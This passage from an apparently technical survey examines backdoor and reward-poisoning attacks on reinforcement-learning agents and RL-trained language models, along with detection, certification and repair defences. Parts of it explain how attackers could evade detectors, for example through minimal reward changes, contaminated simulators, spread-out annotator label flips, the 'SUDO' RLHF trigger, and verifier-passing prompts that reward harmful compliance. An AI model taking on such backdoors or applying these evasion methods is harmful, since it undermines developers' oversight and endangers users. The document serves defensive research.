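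The threshold applies to one state at a time, and the defender can calculate it for whatever state the agent is in without knowing the trigger. But Wu and colleagues calculated their thresholds during test runs in a clean environment, so the published figures are for ordinary states. Sub-policies that have never encountered a yellow sticker may well choose different actions when one appears, which would make the margin smallest in the states where the defender most needs it.

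The opposite result, a high threshold for the attacker's target action, would be worse. If the attacker has poisoned every group, all 50 sub-policies may vote for that action, and the formula gives a reassuring threshold of at least 24. The certificate guarantees only that 24 changes couldn't alter the vote. It doesn't show that the action is good, and it doesn't apply once the attacker has made more than 24 changes.

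A variant of the method adds up votes over several recent states. Wu and colleagues give an example with six sub-policies that split 3 to 3 in the current state, where a single switched vote could decide the action. Over the last seven states the count is 36 to 6, and the decision survives changes to two sub-policies. This might also help against a backdoor, because votes from the normal states before it would outweigh a trigger that appears for only one step. However, the robot would be just as slow to react to a pedestrian. The variant gave stronger certificates than plain voting in Freeway, a road-crossing game where the right action seldom changes from one step to the next, but often gave weaker ones in Breakout and Highway.

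### Limiting the influence of each record

*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) offers a newer certificate based on differential privacy, a technique developed to stop models from revealing any one person's data. The defender adds random noise to each training update, which limits how much any record can affect the result. If an attacker alters r records, the probability of any outcome of training can change by at most a factor of e^ℓ, plus a small allowance δ. The privacy loss ℓ grows with r and shrinks as the noise increases.

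This gives a lower limit on the return J of a policy trained on poisoned data, where b is the highest possible return:

$$J_{\text{poisoned}} \ge e^{-\ell}\,(J_{\text{clean}} - b\,\delta)$$

With ℓ = 0.69 and a negligible δ, the policy keeps at least half of its return. This bound, like any limit on return, gives little information about a backdoor.

The same property protects individual actions. Liu and colleagues train 50 noisy policies and let them vote. A split of 38 to 12 gives the leading action a share of 0.76. If we ignore δ and the uncertainty of estimating shares from 50 votes, the action is safe as long as 0.76e^(−ℓ) > 0.24e^ℓ, or ℓ < 0.58.

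The table shows how many changes an action survives on average, for policies trained with the DQN algorithm. Each dataset has two million steps, divided into 976 trajectories for Freeway and 3,648 for Breakout.

| Game | Method | Noise level | Return without an attack | Altered steps survived | Altered trajectories survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Differential privacy | 0 | 20.1 | No guarantee | No guarantee |
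| Freeway | Differential privacy | 2 | 16.6 | 145.5 | 58.7 |
| Freeway | Differential privacy | 3 | 16.0 | 160.0 | 102.4 |
| Freeway | COPA | None | 16.4 | Not applicable | 10.1 |
| Breakout | Differential privacy | 0 | 385.4 | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Breakout | Differential privacy | 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Breakout | Differential privacy | 2 | 268.4 | 17.7 | 16.9 |
| Breakout | COPA | None | 325.7 | Not applicable | 6.6 |

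At a similar return, the new method tolerates nearly six times as many altered trajectories as COPA in Freeway, but only slightly more in Breakout. The strongest noise lowers the return by about 20% in Freeway and 30% in Breakout, more than most of the backdoor attacks do.

Liu and colleagues also report that return in Freeway falls by no more than half when 7.17% of trajectories are poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. The first figure is 70 of their 976 trajectories. The second would be less than a tenth of one trajectory in the same dataset, so it presumably comes from a much larger one, and the percentages make the improvement look bigger than it is. The new method's clear advantage is that it also works with continuous actions and random environments. COPA's guarantee on return assumes a deterministic game, and computing it requires searching a tree of possible futures, which limited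 the guarantee to the first 400 steps of Freeway and 75 of Breakout.

Both certificates tolerate far less poisoning than the in-range attacks use. In a dataset of two million steps, β = 0.3% means 6,000 altered steps, while the best average in the table is 160. Counting by trajectory helps only if the attacker leaves most trajectories unaltered. If 6,000 altered steps were spread at random over Freeway's 976 trajectories, only about two trajectories would have none.

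Both certificates also count a record as altered however small the change. An attacker who moves most rewards by 0.01 exceeds any limit on the number of altered records, so the minimal-distortion attack is probably the worst case for these certificates. A limit on the size of each change would work better against that attack. Reward recomputation sets such a limit through its tolerance, and the resulting guarantee on value gaps holds in both triggered and ordinary states. However, the defender needs a trusted reward function to use it.

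## Can the backdoor be found in the trained policy?

A defender who has only the trained agent can look for the backdoor in its behaviour. If the warehouse robot has learned to stop at yellow stickers, a test of its actions should work equally well whether the attacker used a bonus of 0.1 or 5. How well the test works depends on how much harm the backdoor does, what the trigger looks like, and whether the defender has a trustworthy place to run the agent. But some methods also use the values that the agent learned from the altered rewards, so the attacker's choice of rewards still affects how well those methods work.

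### Searching for moves that make the agent fail

In competitive games, the trigger can be a series of moves by the opponent. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) trains a new opponent to find such triggers while the suspect agent's network stays frozen. The opponent acts for a fixed number of steps (10 in games with humanoid robots, 40 in a game with four-legged "ants") and then stands still for 50 steps. Its reward is the suspect agent's reward with the sign reversed, so it learns moves that make the agent do badly. The opponent pauses because a triggered agent often takes several steps to fail, even against an opponent that does nothing.

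A humanoid that falls over during the pause has clearly failed. For the ants, the defender first runs the agent 500 times against an inactive opponent, records its loss ℓ (the negative of its total reward) each time, and sets the alarm threshold at

$$T = \text{median}(\ell) + 4 \times 1.4826 \times \text{median}\big(|\ell - \text{median}(\ell)|\big)$$

If losses are normally distributed, this is four standard deviations above the median. The defender needs the environment, its rewards and a copy of the agent that it can run, but not the agent's weights or any record of its training.

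Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents in each setting and classified all of them correctly. The attack they used, BackdooRL, trains the agent to imitate a losing policy after the trigger and a winning one otherwise, rather than altering rewards, so the detector's success can't depend on large reward changes. Even with no false alarms among 50 clean agents, the actual rate could be as high as 6%.

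A single search for a trigger often fails. Guo and colleagues repeated the search from different random starting conditions, and in the hardest cases only 11.6% of searches on ant agents and 36.6% on humanoid agents found a trigger. At an 11.6% success rate, a defender needs about 25 independent searches for a 95% chance of finding one, and a full search takes about six hours on one graphics card. Guo and colleagues also report that three searches were enough to catch every backdoored agent, but this presumably refers to easier cases.

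The method's main weakness is that it relies on the triggered agent failing quickly. Guo and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the detector and made the triggered agent fail more slowly. This evaded detection in all four games but made the backdoor much less effective, and in three games the triggered agent did little worse than a clean one. An attacker who wants the warehouse robot to deliver a parcel to the wrong station doesn't need the robot's performance to collapse, so they may be able to evade detection without weakening the backdoor.

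The SCAB attack by Liu and colleagues also uses an opponent's moves as the trigger. PolicyCleanse could in principle find those moves, but there seems to be no published test of this. *Plan2Cleanse* searches for triggers with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that tries many sequences of moves.

### Searching for a pattern in the observation

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *BIRD*, search for a change to the agent's observations instead. They use the agent's own value estimates, on the theory that poisoned training taught it to expect high rewards when the trigger is present. The search looks for a pattern Δ that raises those estimates as much as possible:

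$$\max_{\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_s\big[Q(s+\Delta,\ \pi(s+\Delta))\big] - \text{penalties for large or scattered patterns}$$

The defender then adds Δ to every observation, runs the agent in a clean environment and measures how its true return changes:

$$\phi = \frac{\text{return with } \Delta - \text{return without } \Delta}{\text{largest possible difference in return}}$$

A backdoored agent should perform very badly with the pattern its value network rates highest. Poisoning has not distorted a clean agent's value estimates, so its highest-rated pattern should either help or make little difference. Chen and colleagues flag an agent if φ is −0.9 or lower. The defender needs the policy, its value network and a clean environment.

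Chen and colleagues tested BIRD on five backdoored and five clean policies in each of nine settings. They report F1 scores, which combine missed detections and false alarms and equal 1 for a perfect detector. On Q\*bert the score was 0.909, so BIRD caught all five backdoored policies and wrongly flagged one clean one. In You Shall Not Pass, where one robot tries to block another, the score was 0.667, the same as if BIRD had flagged all ten policies. Five clean policies are also too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, because even with no false alarms the true rate could be as high as 45%.

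### When the altered rewards still matter

BIRD's search works only if the trigger raises the agent's value estimates, and Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker gives an "ultra-high" reward for the target action. An attacker who minimises the reward changes can remove this rise in value. Suppose the warehouse robot sees a yellow sticker for one step, and the attacker wants it to wait.

| Change to the rewards | Learned value of waiting | Learned value of going forward | Value of the best-looking action |
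|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Waiting raised by 5 | 5.81 | 0.90 | 5.81 |
| Waiting raised by 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Waiting raised by 0.05, forward lowered by 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

In all three attacks, the robot learns to wait. With the large bonus, the sticker greatly raises the network's value estimate, so BIRD's search should find it easily. With the 0.1 bonus, the sticker raises the estimate by only 0.01, which is probably too little to stand out from the network's errors. In the third attack, which has the smallest total squared change, the sticker lowers the estimate, so the search would move away from it.

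Large reward changes don't guarantee a signal either. SleeperNets sets rewards so that in a triggered state the target action has a value of 1 and every other action has a value of 0. The trigger therefore lowers the agent's value estimate in any state normally worth more than 1, however large the altered reward is. Under the theory behind Q-Incept, the trigger raises the estimate by at most the in-range bonus.

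An attacker who supplies the finished agent could also hide the signal. Chen and colleagues discuss an attacker who pairs a backdoored policy with a clean value network, which never learned to assign the trigger a high value.

BIRD's threshold may also be too strict to catch some backdoors. When Zhang and colleagues varied the margin of their minimal-distortion attack, triggered return fell by at most 89.16%. If the largest possible difference in return is about equal to a normal agent's return, a threshold of −0.9 would miss all of those backdoors even if the search found the exact trigger. Chen and colleagues say that poorly trained agents need a different threshold, but a less strict one risks more false alarms. In the attack's separate CartPole comparison, return fell almost to zero, which would easily cross the threshold.

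Nobody seems to have tested BIRD against the minimal-distortion attack, so it is unknown how much these problems matter in practice.

### Working backwards from failed runs

*SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) avoids using the value estimates by starting with runs in which the agent has already failed. It then finds the trigger in two stages.

First, a model learns to predict each run's final reward from its steps and weights each step by how much it contributed. In failed runs, the steps with the highest weights are the most likely to contain the trigger. Second, the method hides as much of the observations at those steps as it can without changing the agent's action. If the robot still stops when everything except the yellow sticker is hidden, the sticker is probably the trigger.

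In Pong, this method recovered the trigger from 100 failed and 900 successful runs, with an F1 score of 0.998 against the real trigger. With 20 failed and 180 successful runs, the score was 0.978. The defender needs the agent's policy and the environment where it operates, but not a clean environment or any knowledge of the trigger.

SHINE needs the trigger to appear, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it works only after the backdoor has caused damage. Twenty failed runs might be acceptable in Pong, but not for a robot that drives off a loading dock in each one. The lowest trigger frequency they tested was also high, at 10% of steps, or about 200 triggered steps in a 2,000-step game. An attacker who shows the trigger once, at a critical moment, would leave far less evidence.

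The method may also miss a backdoor that does harm without lowering the agent's reward, such as one that makes a robot divert a parcel while still collecting its delivery reward. Yuan and colleagues treat such attacks as unsuccessful, even though the attacker has probably achieved their goal.

SHINE normally assumes that the trigger has a fixed shape and position. When Yuan and colleagues tried to build a backdoor with a moving trigger in Pong, the attack worked poorly. It lowered the agent's score by 30.3% with a fixed target action and by 1.2% without one. They describe how to adapt SHINE to a moving trigger, but they couldn't test the adaptation properly without a strong attack of this kind.

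### Filtering the trigger out

A defender can also try to make the backdoor harmless without finding it. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calls this sanitisation. Its method removes the parts of each observation that hardly vary in normal operation, on the assumption that the trigger is hidden there.

The defender runs the agent in a clean environment and collects n observations, each written as a list of D numbers. From these they calculate the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together, and split it into independent directions uᵢ with variances λᵢ:

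$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_j s_j^{\top} = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \lambda_i\, u_i u_i^{\top}$$

The d directions with the largest variances form the safe subspace. From then on, the agent receives only the part of each observation that lies in that subspace.

Bharti and colleagues tested a filter on a version of Boxing in which the agent reads 32 bytes of the game's memory. One byte is always 0 in normal play, and the trigger sets it to 255. Since that byte never varies in clean data, the filter deletes it, so the agent can't respond to the trigger. In Breakout, the filter erased a small square from the corner of the image.

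The method comes with a guarantee on the agent's return while the attacker is inserting triggers, unlike the return guarantees for corruption-robust training. If n is large enough, then with high probability

$$V^{*} - V_{\text{filtered}} \;\le\; \frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i=d+1}^{D}\lambda_i} \;+\; \varepsilon$$

Here V\* is the best possible return, and L limits how sharply the agent's action probabilities can change when the observation changes. The first term is the loss from deleting real information. The second is the error from estimating the safe subspace, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

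The bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100, but the factor 1/(1−γ)² is 10,000. If L is 1, the bound is below 100 only when the square root is below 0.01. The guarantee works best when the deleted directions contain no variation, as with Boxing's unused byte.

The number of clean observations a defender needs depends on the task. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies the same idea to software that controls mobile-phone networks and reports 100% recovery with as few as eight clean observations. Eight observations can define at most eight directions, so normal observations in that task probably vary in only a few ways.

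### When the trigger looks natural

The guarantee requires the trigger to lie entirely outside the safe subspace, but attackers don't have to meet this condition. Rathbun and colleagues, for example, define the trigger as a function applied to the state, with no limit on which directions it changes. If part of the trigger overlaps with normal variation, the filter passes that part on to the agent. Keeping fewer directions might remove the trigger, but it also removes things the agent needs to see, such as the ball in Breakout.

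*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) shows that in-distribution triggers, which resemble things the agent sees in normal operation, can also fall inside the safe subspace and evade sanitisation. In a warehouse with yellow floor markings, for example, a yellow sticker might change the agent's observations in the same directions as the markings do.

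The minimal-distortion attack is an extreme case because its CartPole trigger is the cart's position, which the agent needs to know to balance the pole. A filter that removed the trigger would also remove that information.

BIRD could simulate this trigger by changing the cart position that the agent sees, but a clean agent may also drop the pole if it sees a false position. A large fall in return would therefore not show that the agent has a backdoor. Starting the cart in unusual positions avoids this problem because the agent's readings are then correct.

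*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* proposes monitoring the network's activations instead, which are the outputs of its individual neurons for a given observation. The defender runs the agent in a clean environment, records its activations and trains a simple classifier to recognise the normal patterns. During deployment, the classifier flags patterns that don't fit, so the defender can block the agent's action. In experiments on Breakout, activations differed when the trigger was present, even if it blended into the game.

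This method doesn't use rewards or value estimates, so it could in principle detect a backdoor planted with very small reward changes. It needs access to the network's internals and a clean environment. Chen and colleagues found some indirect support for it. The real trigger and BIRD's imperfect copy strongly activated many of the same neurons, so triggers may use a recognisable pathway through the network.

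But a harmful action doesn't have to produce an unfamiliar activation pattern. If the robot normally waits for pedestrians and learns to treat a yellow sticker as one, its later layers could look normal when it stops for the sticker. A detector could also wrongly flag a clean agent, which may have unusual activations in a state it has rarely seen. Minimal-distortion triggers are such rare states, and nobody seems to have tested activation detectors on them.

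### Repairing the agent

More training in a clean environment does very little to remove the backdoor, because the trigger never appears there and the agent gets no training signal to change its response to it. BIRD and SHINE retrain the agent with the recovered trigger present and the true rewards. Both also limit how far the agent's behaviour in clean states can move from the original.

BIRD first resets the 10 to 30 neurons that respond most strongly to the recovered trigger, in case that trigger isn't an exact copy of the real one. In a cooperative battle game with the real trigger present, agents repaired with this step won 90.7% of games, compared with 6.7% for agents repaired without it. The table gives average game scores from the tests by Chen and colleagues.

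| Game | Trigger | No defence | More clean training | Sanitisation | BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Absent | 298 | 317 | 142 | 320 |
| Breakout | Present | 8.0 | 10.6 | 140 | 269 |
| Q\*bert | Absent | 13,488 | 13,151 | 4,941 | 13,389 |
| Q\*bert | Present | 150 | 173 | 6,180 | 12,694 |
| Space Invaders | Absent | 610 | 614 | 238 | 529 |
| Space Invaders | Present | 19 | 21 | 325 | 543 |
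| Seaquest | Absent | 1,719 | 1,785 | 932 | 1,741 |
| Seaquest | Present | 146 | 159 | 853 | 1,686 |

BIRD restored most of the lost score in every game. Sanitisation helped when the trigger was present but cut the agent's normal score by about half or more, probably because it removed useful details along with the trigger. These agents came from TrojDRL, and the default poisoning rate in the Space Invaders tests was 10%. That is more than 30 times the highest rate Q-Incept used on Atari games, so the results may not apply to in-range attacks.

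*BehaviorGuard* separately tests BIRD. In Breakout, the repaired agent scored 404 with the trigger present, while the original agent scored 445 without the trigger.

SHINE also did well in tests by its developers, Yuan and colleagues. When the trigger appeared at random, SHINE raised the backdoored agent's score from 16.4 to 28.6 in Breakout and from 108 to 833 in Space Invaders. Clean agents lost little or nothing when treated with SHINE, so a defender could use it without first deciding whether an agent has a backdoor. In the same Breakout test, sanitisation scored 2.5, which is worse than no defence. Both comparisons in which sanitisation did badly come from researchers proposing a rival method, although Yuan and colleagues say they tried several settings and reported the best.

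### The need for a clean environment

BIRD, sanitisation and activation detection all need a place to run the agent where the trigger can't appear. Bharti and colleagues suggest test-driving a suspect car in an enclosed facility for a few days. Yuan and colleagues argue that this is often unrealistic, because a useful test of a self-driving car needs realistic traffic. Most users would have to get a simulator from a specialised supplier, and attackers could access it too.

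A small amount of contamination can defeat the filter. Suppose a malicious simulator sets Boxing's unused byte to 255 in 1% of the supposedly clean observations. The average square of that byte then rises from 0 to

$$0.01 \times 255^2 \approx 650$$

The filter may now keep the byte as a normal part of the game. An activation detector trained on these observations could likewise learn to classify the triggered pattern as normal.

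SHINE doesn't need a clean environment, but it needs triggered runs in which the agent performs badly. In a malicious simulator such as Daze's, an agent that takes the backdoor action when triggered loses no reward. The agent would fail only after deployment, so the defender would have to collect the failed runs there.

Retraining also requires trusted rewards, because an attacker who can still alter the rewards can teach the policy the backdoor again. A defender who had no trusted reward function during the original training will often have none for retraining either.

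### What cryptography rules out

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors in classifiers are practically impossible to detect, assuming that certain cryptographic problems cannot be solved in a reasonable time.

One result applies to any classifier that a defender can test only by giving it inputs. Whoever supplies the classifier can add a backdoor that responds only to inputs containing a valid digital signature, which nobody can forge without a secret key. Even a defender who could also run the original would have practically no chance of finding an input on which the two classifiers differ. The other result holds even if the defender can read every weight in the network, but it covers only a few training methods. In these cases, the attacker plants the backdoor by tampering with the random numbers used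 in training.

A policy that chooses from a fixed set of actions is mathematically a classifier, so the first result should carry over to a policy from an untrusted supplier. Running the agent to search for triggers would not find such a backdoor, however long the search. The result does not guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from a defender who can inspect the network, because a signature check might be visible there.

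Neither result shows that an attacker could plant such a backdoor by altering rewards. In the first result, the supplier builds the signature check directly into the classifier. A reward-poisoning attacker has to rely on ordinary training to teach the agent the trigger, and training is very unlikely to produce a network that verifies signatures. A trigger that an agent can learn from a few thousand examples, such as a yellow sticker, should be much easier to find. The second result doesn't cover the usual algorithms for deep reinforcement learning, so it is unknown whether a backdoor in a network trained with them can be undetectable to someone who reads its weights.

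The proofs also concern only detection before the backdoor activates, so a monitor can still detect the harmful actions when they happen. A physical robot may be safer from signature triggers, because a signature has to be exactly right and camera images vary slightly from one frame to the next.

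## Do the same defences work for language models trained with reinforcement learning?

When a language model is trained with reinforcement learning, the model is the agent, the prompt is its observation, and the response is its action. The trigger can be a word or phrase in the prompt. The attacker usually wants the model to comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. How well the earlier defences work here depends mostly on where the rewards come from, because a defender can recompute some rewards exactly, while others depend on human opinion.

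### Two sources of reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a network that gives each response a score r, so that the scores predict the annotators' choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The language model then learns to write responses that score highly. If annotators prefer a refusal to a harmful answer 75% of the time, the best-fitting difference between their scores is ln 3, or about 1.1. If an attacker reverses those labels for prompts that contain a trigger, the difference for those prompts becomes −1.1.

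A small attack on RLHF reverses a few preference labels. The reward model trained on these labels then produces false rewards, so the attacker doesn't edit any rewards directly. A range check can't detect the reversed labels, because a label has only two possible values and both are normal.

The other common source of reward is a verifier, a program that checks answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes some verifiers that compare a final answer with a reference answer and others that run the response, for instance by testing code. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so a small attack changes only a few verdicts, but each change shifts the reward by its full range.

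### From reversed labels to a backdoored model

The early evidence on RLHF comes from Rando and Tramèr's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023). They simulated dishonest annotators in a dataset of about 42,500 comparisons from Anthropic by adding the word "SUDO" to a random share of the prompts and reversing the labels for those prompts. The table shows how often a seven-billion-parameter reward model scored the original annotator's preferred response higher.

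| Labels reversed | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

With only 212 reversed labels, the reward model scored the wrong response higher more than half the time when the trigger was present. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts didn't fall, so a standard test would have missed the attack.

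Getting the backdoor into the language model was harder. At that stage the attacker controls neither the responses, which the language model writes, nor their scores, which come from the reward model. When Rando and Tramèr trained LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, they had to reverse about 5% of the labels for the backdoor to appear, though 3% was enough if they trained for two passes over the data instead of one or poisoned only prompts about murder. The murder backdoor generalised poorly to other harmful topics, but the one planted at 5% worked on topics the attacker had not poisoned.

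Rando and Tramèr called RLHF surprisingly robust, even though they made two assumptions that help the attacker. They assumed that both stages use the same prompts and that nobody checks the labels.

The 5% figure may still be too low for an attacker who can only reverse labels. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) reversed 5% of the reward model's labels and measured an attack success rate near zero. They then also poisoned 2% of the refusal examples in supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which the model imitates example responses. This combined attack worked on their larger models, Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 4B and 8B, but failed on Qwen3 1.7B. Rando and Tramèr also included their poisoned data in supervised fine-tuning, which could explain part of the difference in results, although they say their attack works without this step.

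Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is much easier to poison. It skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons directly. On Qwen3 1.7B, Sanderson and colleagues reached 92.8% attack success by reversing 1.5% of the labels, and 100% by reversing 2%.

They also reached 100% by poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the comparisons, which they describe as the same total budget of 1.5%. But the two datasets differ in size. The split attack needed about 23 refusal examples and 425 comparisons, about 30% fewer poisoned examples than the roughly 640 comparisons in the DPO attack at 1.5%. A defender who audits only one of the datasets could easily underestimate the attack.

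### Auditing the labels

The obvious audit is to have trusted people label a random sample of the comparisons again. Suppose an attacker has reversed 0.5% of the labels. If relabelling were perfect, every honest label would match the new one and every reversed label would not. About 600 checks would then give a 95% chance of finding at least one reversed label:

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{600} \approx 0.95$$

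Preferences have no exact answer to recompute, however, and honest annotators often disagree. If they normally disagree 25% of the time, a reversed label disagrees with the new label 75% of the time. The overall disagreement rises only to

$$0.995 \times 0.25 + 0.005 \times 0.75 = 25.25\%$$

A defender would need about 185,000 relabelled pairs to confirm this rise at a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, according to the sample-size formula for averages. That is more than four times the size of the Anthropic dataset. The defender would also have to know the normal disagreement rate with an error well below a quarter of a percentage point.

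The audit becomes much more practical at the higher rates that some attacks need.

| Labels reversed | What that rate achieved | Checks needed if relabelling is perfect | Disagreement, if normally 25% | Relabelled pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Misled a reward model when triggered | 600 | 25.25% | 185,000 |
| 1.5% | 92.8% attack success with DPO | 200 | 25.75% | 21,000 |
| 5% | A working backdoor after RLHF | 60 | 27.5% | 1,900 |

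A trusted reward model could relabel every pair cheaply, but its disagreement with a label is no clearer a sign of poisoning than a person's. Rando and Tramèr's clean model agreed with 73.1% of honest labels, so it would wrongly flag about 27% of them. If it checked all 42,500 pairs, reversing 0.5% of the labels would raise the number of flags by only 1.1 standard deviations, an increase that could easily occur by chance.

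As with numerical rewards, which records the defender checks matters more than how many. A defender who suspected the word "SUDO" could relabel just six pairs containing it and raise an alarm if four or more of the new labels disagreed with the originals. This would catch the attack 83% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 4%.

### Tracing labels to annotators

Grouping the labels by annotator can help a defender who doesn't know the trigger. Suppose 200 annotators each labelled about 213 pairs, and one of them reversed every label. That person's labels would make up 0.5% of the dataset.

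The defender relabels 18 pairs from each annotator and investigates anyone with at least 12 disagreements. This check has an 86% chance of catching the dishonest annotator and about a 5% chance of wrongly accusing anyone. It takes 3,600 relabelled pairs in total instead of 185,000.

The reduction in relabelling depends on the attacker's labels being concentrated among a few annotators. If ten colluding annotators each reversed one label in ten, their disagreement rates would rise only from 25% to 30%. Detecting one of them would require relabelling about 1,400 of that person's pairs, but that person labelled only 213.

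Published methods for judging annotators mostly target carelessness. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses conflicting labels on the same comparison to estimate each annotator's reliability together with the true preferences. The Anthropic dataset has only one annotator per comparison, so a developer would have to pay for more labels to use this method. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) monitors annotators with test questions. An attacker could answer these honestly and reverse labels only when the trigger is present.

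Removing unusual annotators can also alter the preferences a model learns. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators from preference data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. A filter meant to remove a 0.5% attack could therefore change the model's values far more than the attack would.

A simpler precaution is to have one person write the prompt and another rank the responses, which Rando and Tramèr mention as a way to improve robustness. An attacker working alone could still put a trigger in a prompt but could not choose how the responses are ranked. In the Anthropic dataset, the same person did both tasks. Nobody seems to have tested how much separating them helps.

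### Training that tolerates reversed labels

For a simplified form of DPO, there is a minimum number of labels that an attacker has to reverse. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study models that score each response with a weighted sum of fixed features. Reversing a label changes the training gradient, the direction in which training pushes the weights, by a fixed vector of length at most 2c, where c is a DPO setting. If g is the gradient that honest labels would produce at the attacker's target policy, the reversed labels have to cancel it:

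$$\text{number of reversed labels} \ge \frac{\lVert g \rVert}{2c}$$

With c = 0.1 and a gradient of length 40, the attacker needs at least 200 reversals. This minimum plays the same role as the value gap does for numerical rewards, but a defender can calculate it only for a particular target policy and only with unpoisoned labels.

The same researchers, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), turned this result into a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They rank the comparisons by how much a reversal could change the gradient and remove the top K. The ranking depends only on how different the two responses are, so reversing labels can't affect it. If K is at least the true number of reversals, the method limits how far the trained policy can drift from one trained on clean data.

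The tests used 160,000 comparisons with 30% of the labels reversed. When the attacker had reversed the most influential labels, the defence cut a measure of the policy's drift from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attacker with a specific target policy, the defence improved by only 9.3% on a version of DPO with the same drift penalty but no removals.

This is weak evidence about backdoors. Yang and colleagues found that, at low poisoning rates, losing useful data and adding bias through the penalty can do more harm than the attack. None of the main tests involves a trigger, and measuring drift on ordinary test prompts would barely detect a change that appears only on rare prompts with a trigger. The guarantee is stronger because it limits drift on every prompt, including those with a trigger. But the limit can be very loose, and the proof covers only the simplified models, not full language models.

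### Rerunning the verifier

When a verifier program assigns the rewards, the defender can easily recompute them by running a trusted copy of the program on the stored responses. If the program is deterministic, the perfect audit becomes realistic. Rerunning the program on 600 random responses is then enough to expose an attack on 0.5% of verdicts, and rerunning it on all of them is often practical.

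The comparison has to be exact, because a common training algorithm can magnify tiny changes. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt and learns from how each reward compares with the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose all eight responses in a GRPO group earn 1, so the model learns nothing from them. If an attacker changes one reward to 1.01, that response gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as if the attacker had changed it to 2. The guarantee that a small tolerance permits only small value gaps therefore doesn't carry over to GRPO.

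Rerunning the verifier also requires a trusted answer key, because if the attacker changed the key, the rerun reproduces the wrong verdict. However, a wrong key has no effect if the model never gives the matching answer, since every response then earns 0. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) classifies wrong labels by whether the model ever produces the matching answer. A defender with limited time could first check the keys that the model's responses sometimes match.

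Some newer rewards are computed without an answer key. *Checking the Checkers* gives two examples, a majority vote among the model's own answers and a judge that scores responses against a rubric. A defender could recompute these rewards, but rerunning a poisoned judge would reproduce its errors.

### Ordinary verifier errors

Verifiers also make honest mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* shows that, in a simple model of GRPO, errors scale the learning signal by

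$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

where ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and ρ⁻ the share of right answers that it rejects. The formula assumes that errors depend only on whether the answer is right. A backdoor breaks this assumption. If an attacker reverses every verdict on the 0.5% of prompts that contain a trigger, J is about 0.99 overall but −1 on those prompts, where training now favours wrong answers.

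Studies disagree about how much random label errors reduce accuracy. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports measurable losses with 20–30% wrong labels and finds no safe level. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) finds that accuracy stays close to normal in most settings with up to 30% wrong labels. The disagreement hardly matters to a defender, because both studies test error rates far above 0.5% and measure ordinary performance, which a backdoor is designed to preserve.

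*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses a small language model to recheck answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. This could also expose tampering that makes the checker reject correct answers, but it would miss tampering that makes the checker accept bad ones.

### When every verdict is correct

An attacker can also poison the prompts without changing the verifier. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) added 200 prompts, about 2% of the training data on average, that combined a checkable problem with a harmful request. The prompts tied a correct answer to compliance with the request, but the verifier checked only the answer. Rerunning the verifier would reveal nothing wrong because it worked as intended. The table shows results for models trained on mathematics.

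| Model | Attack success, clean training | Attack success, poisoned training | Task accuracy, clean | Task accuracy, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.5% | 74.4% | 62.1% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.6% | 67.1% | 64.7% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.2% | 64.3% | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.7% | 73.2% | 21.3% | 21.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 10.7% | 75.7% | 37.9% | 38.1% |

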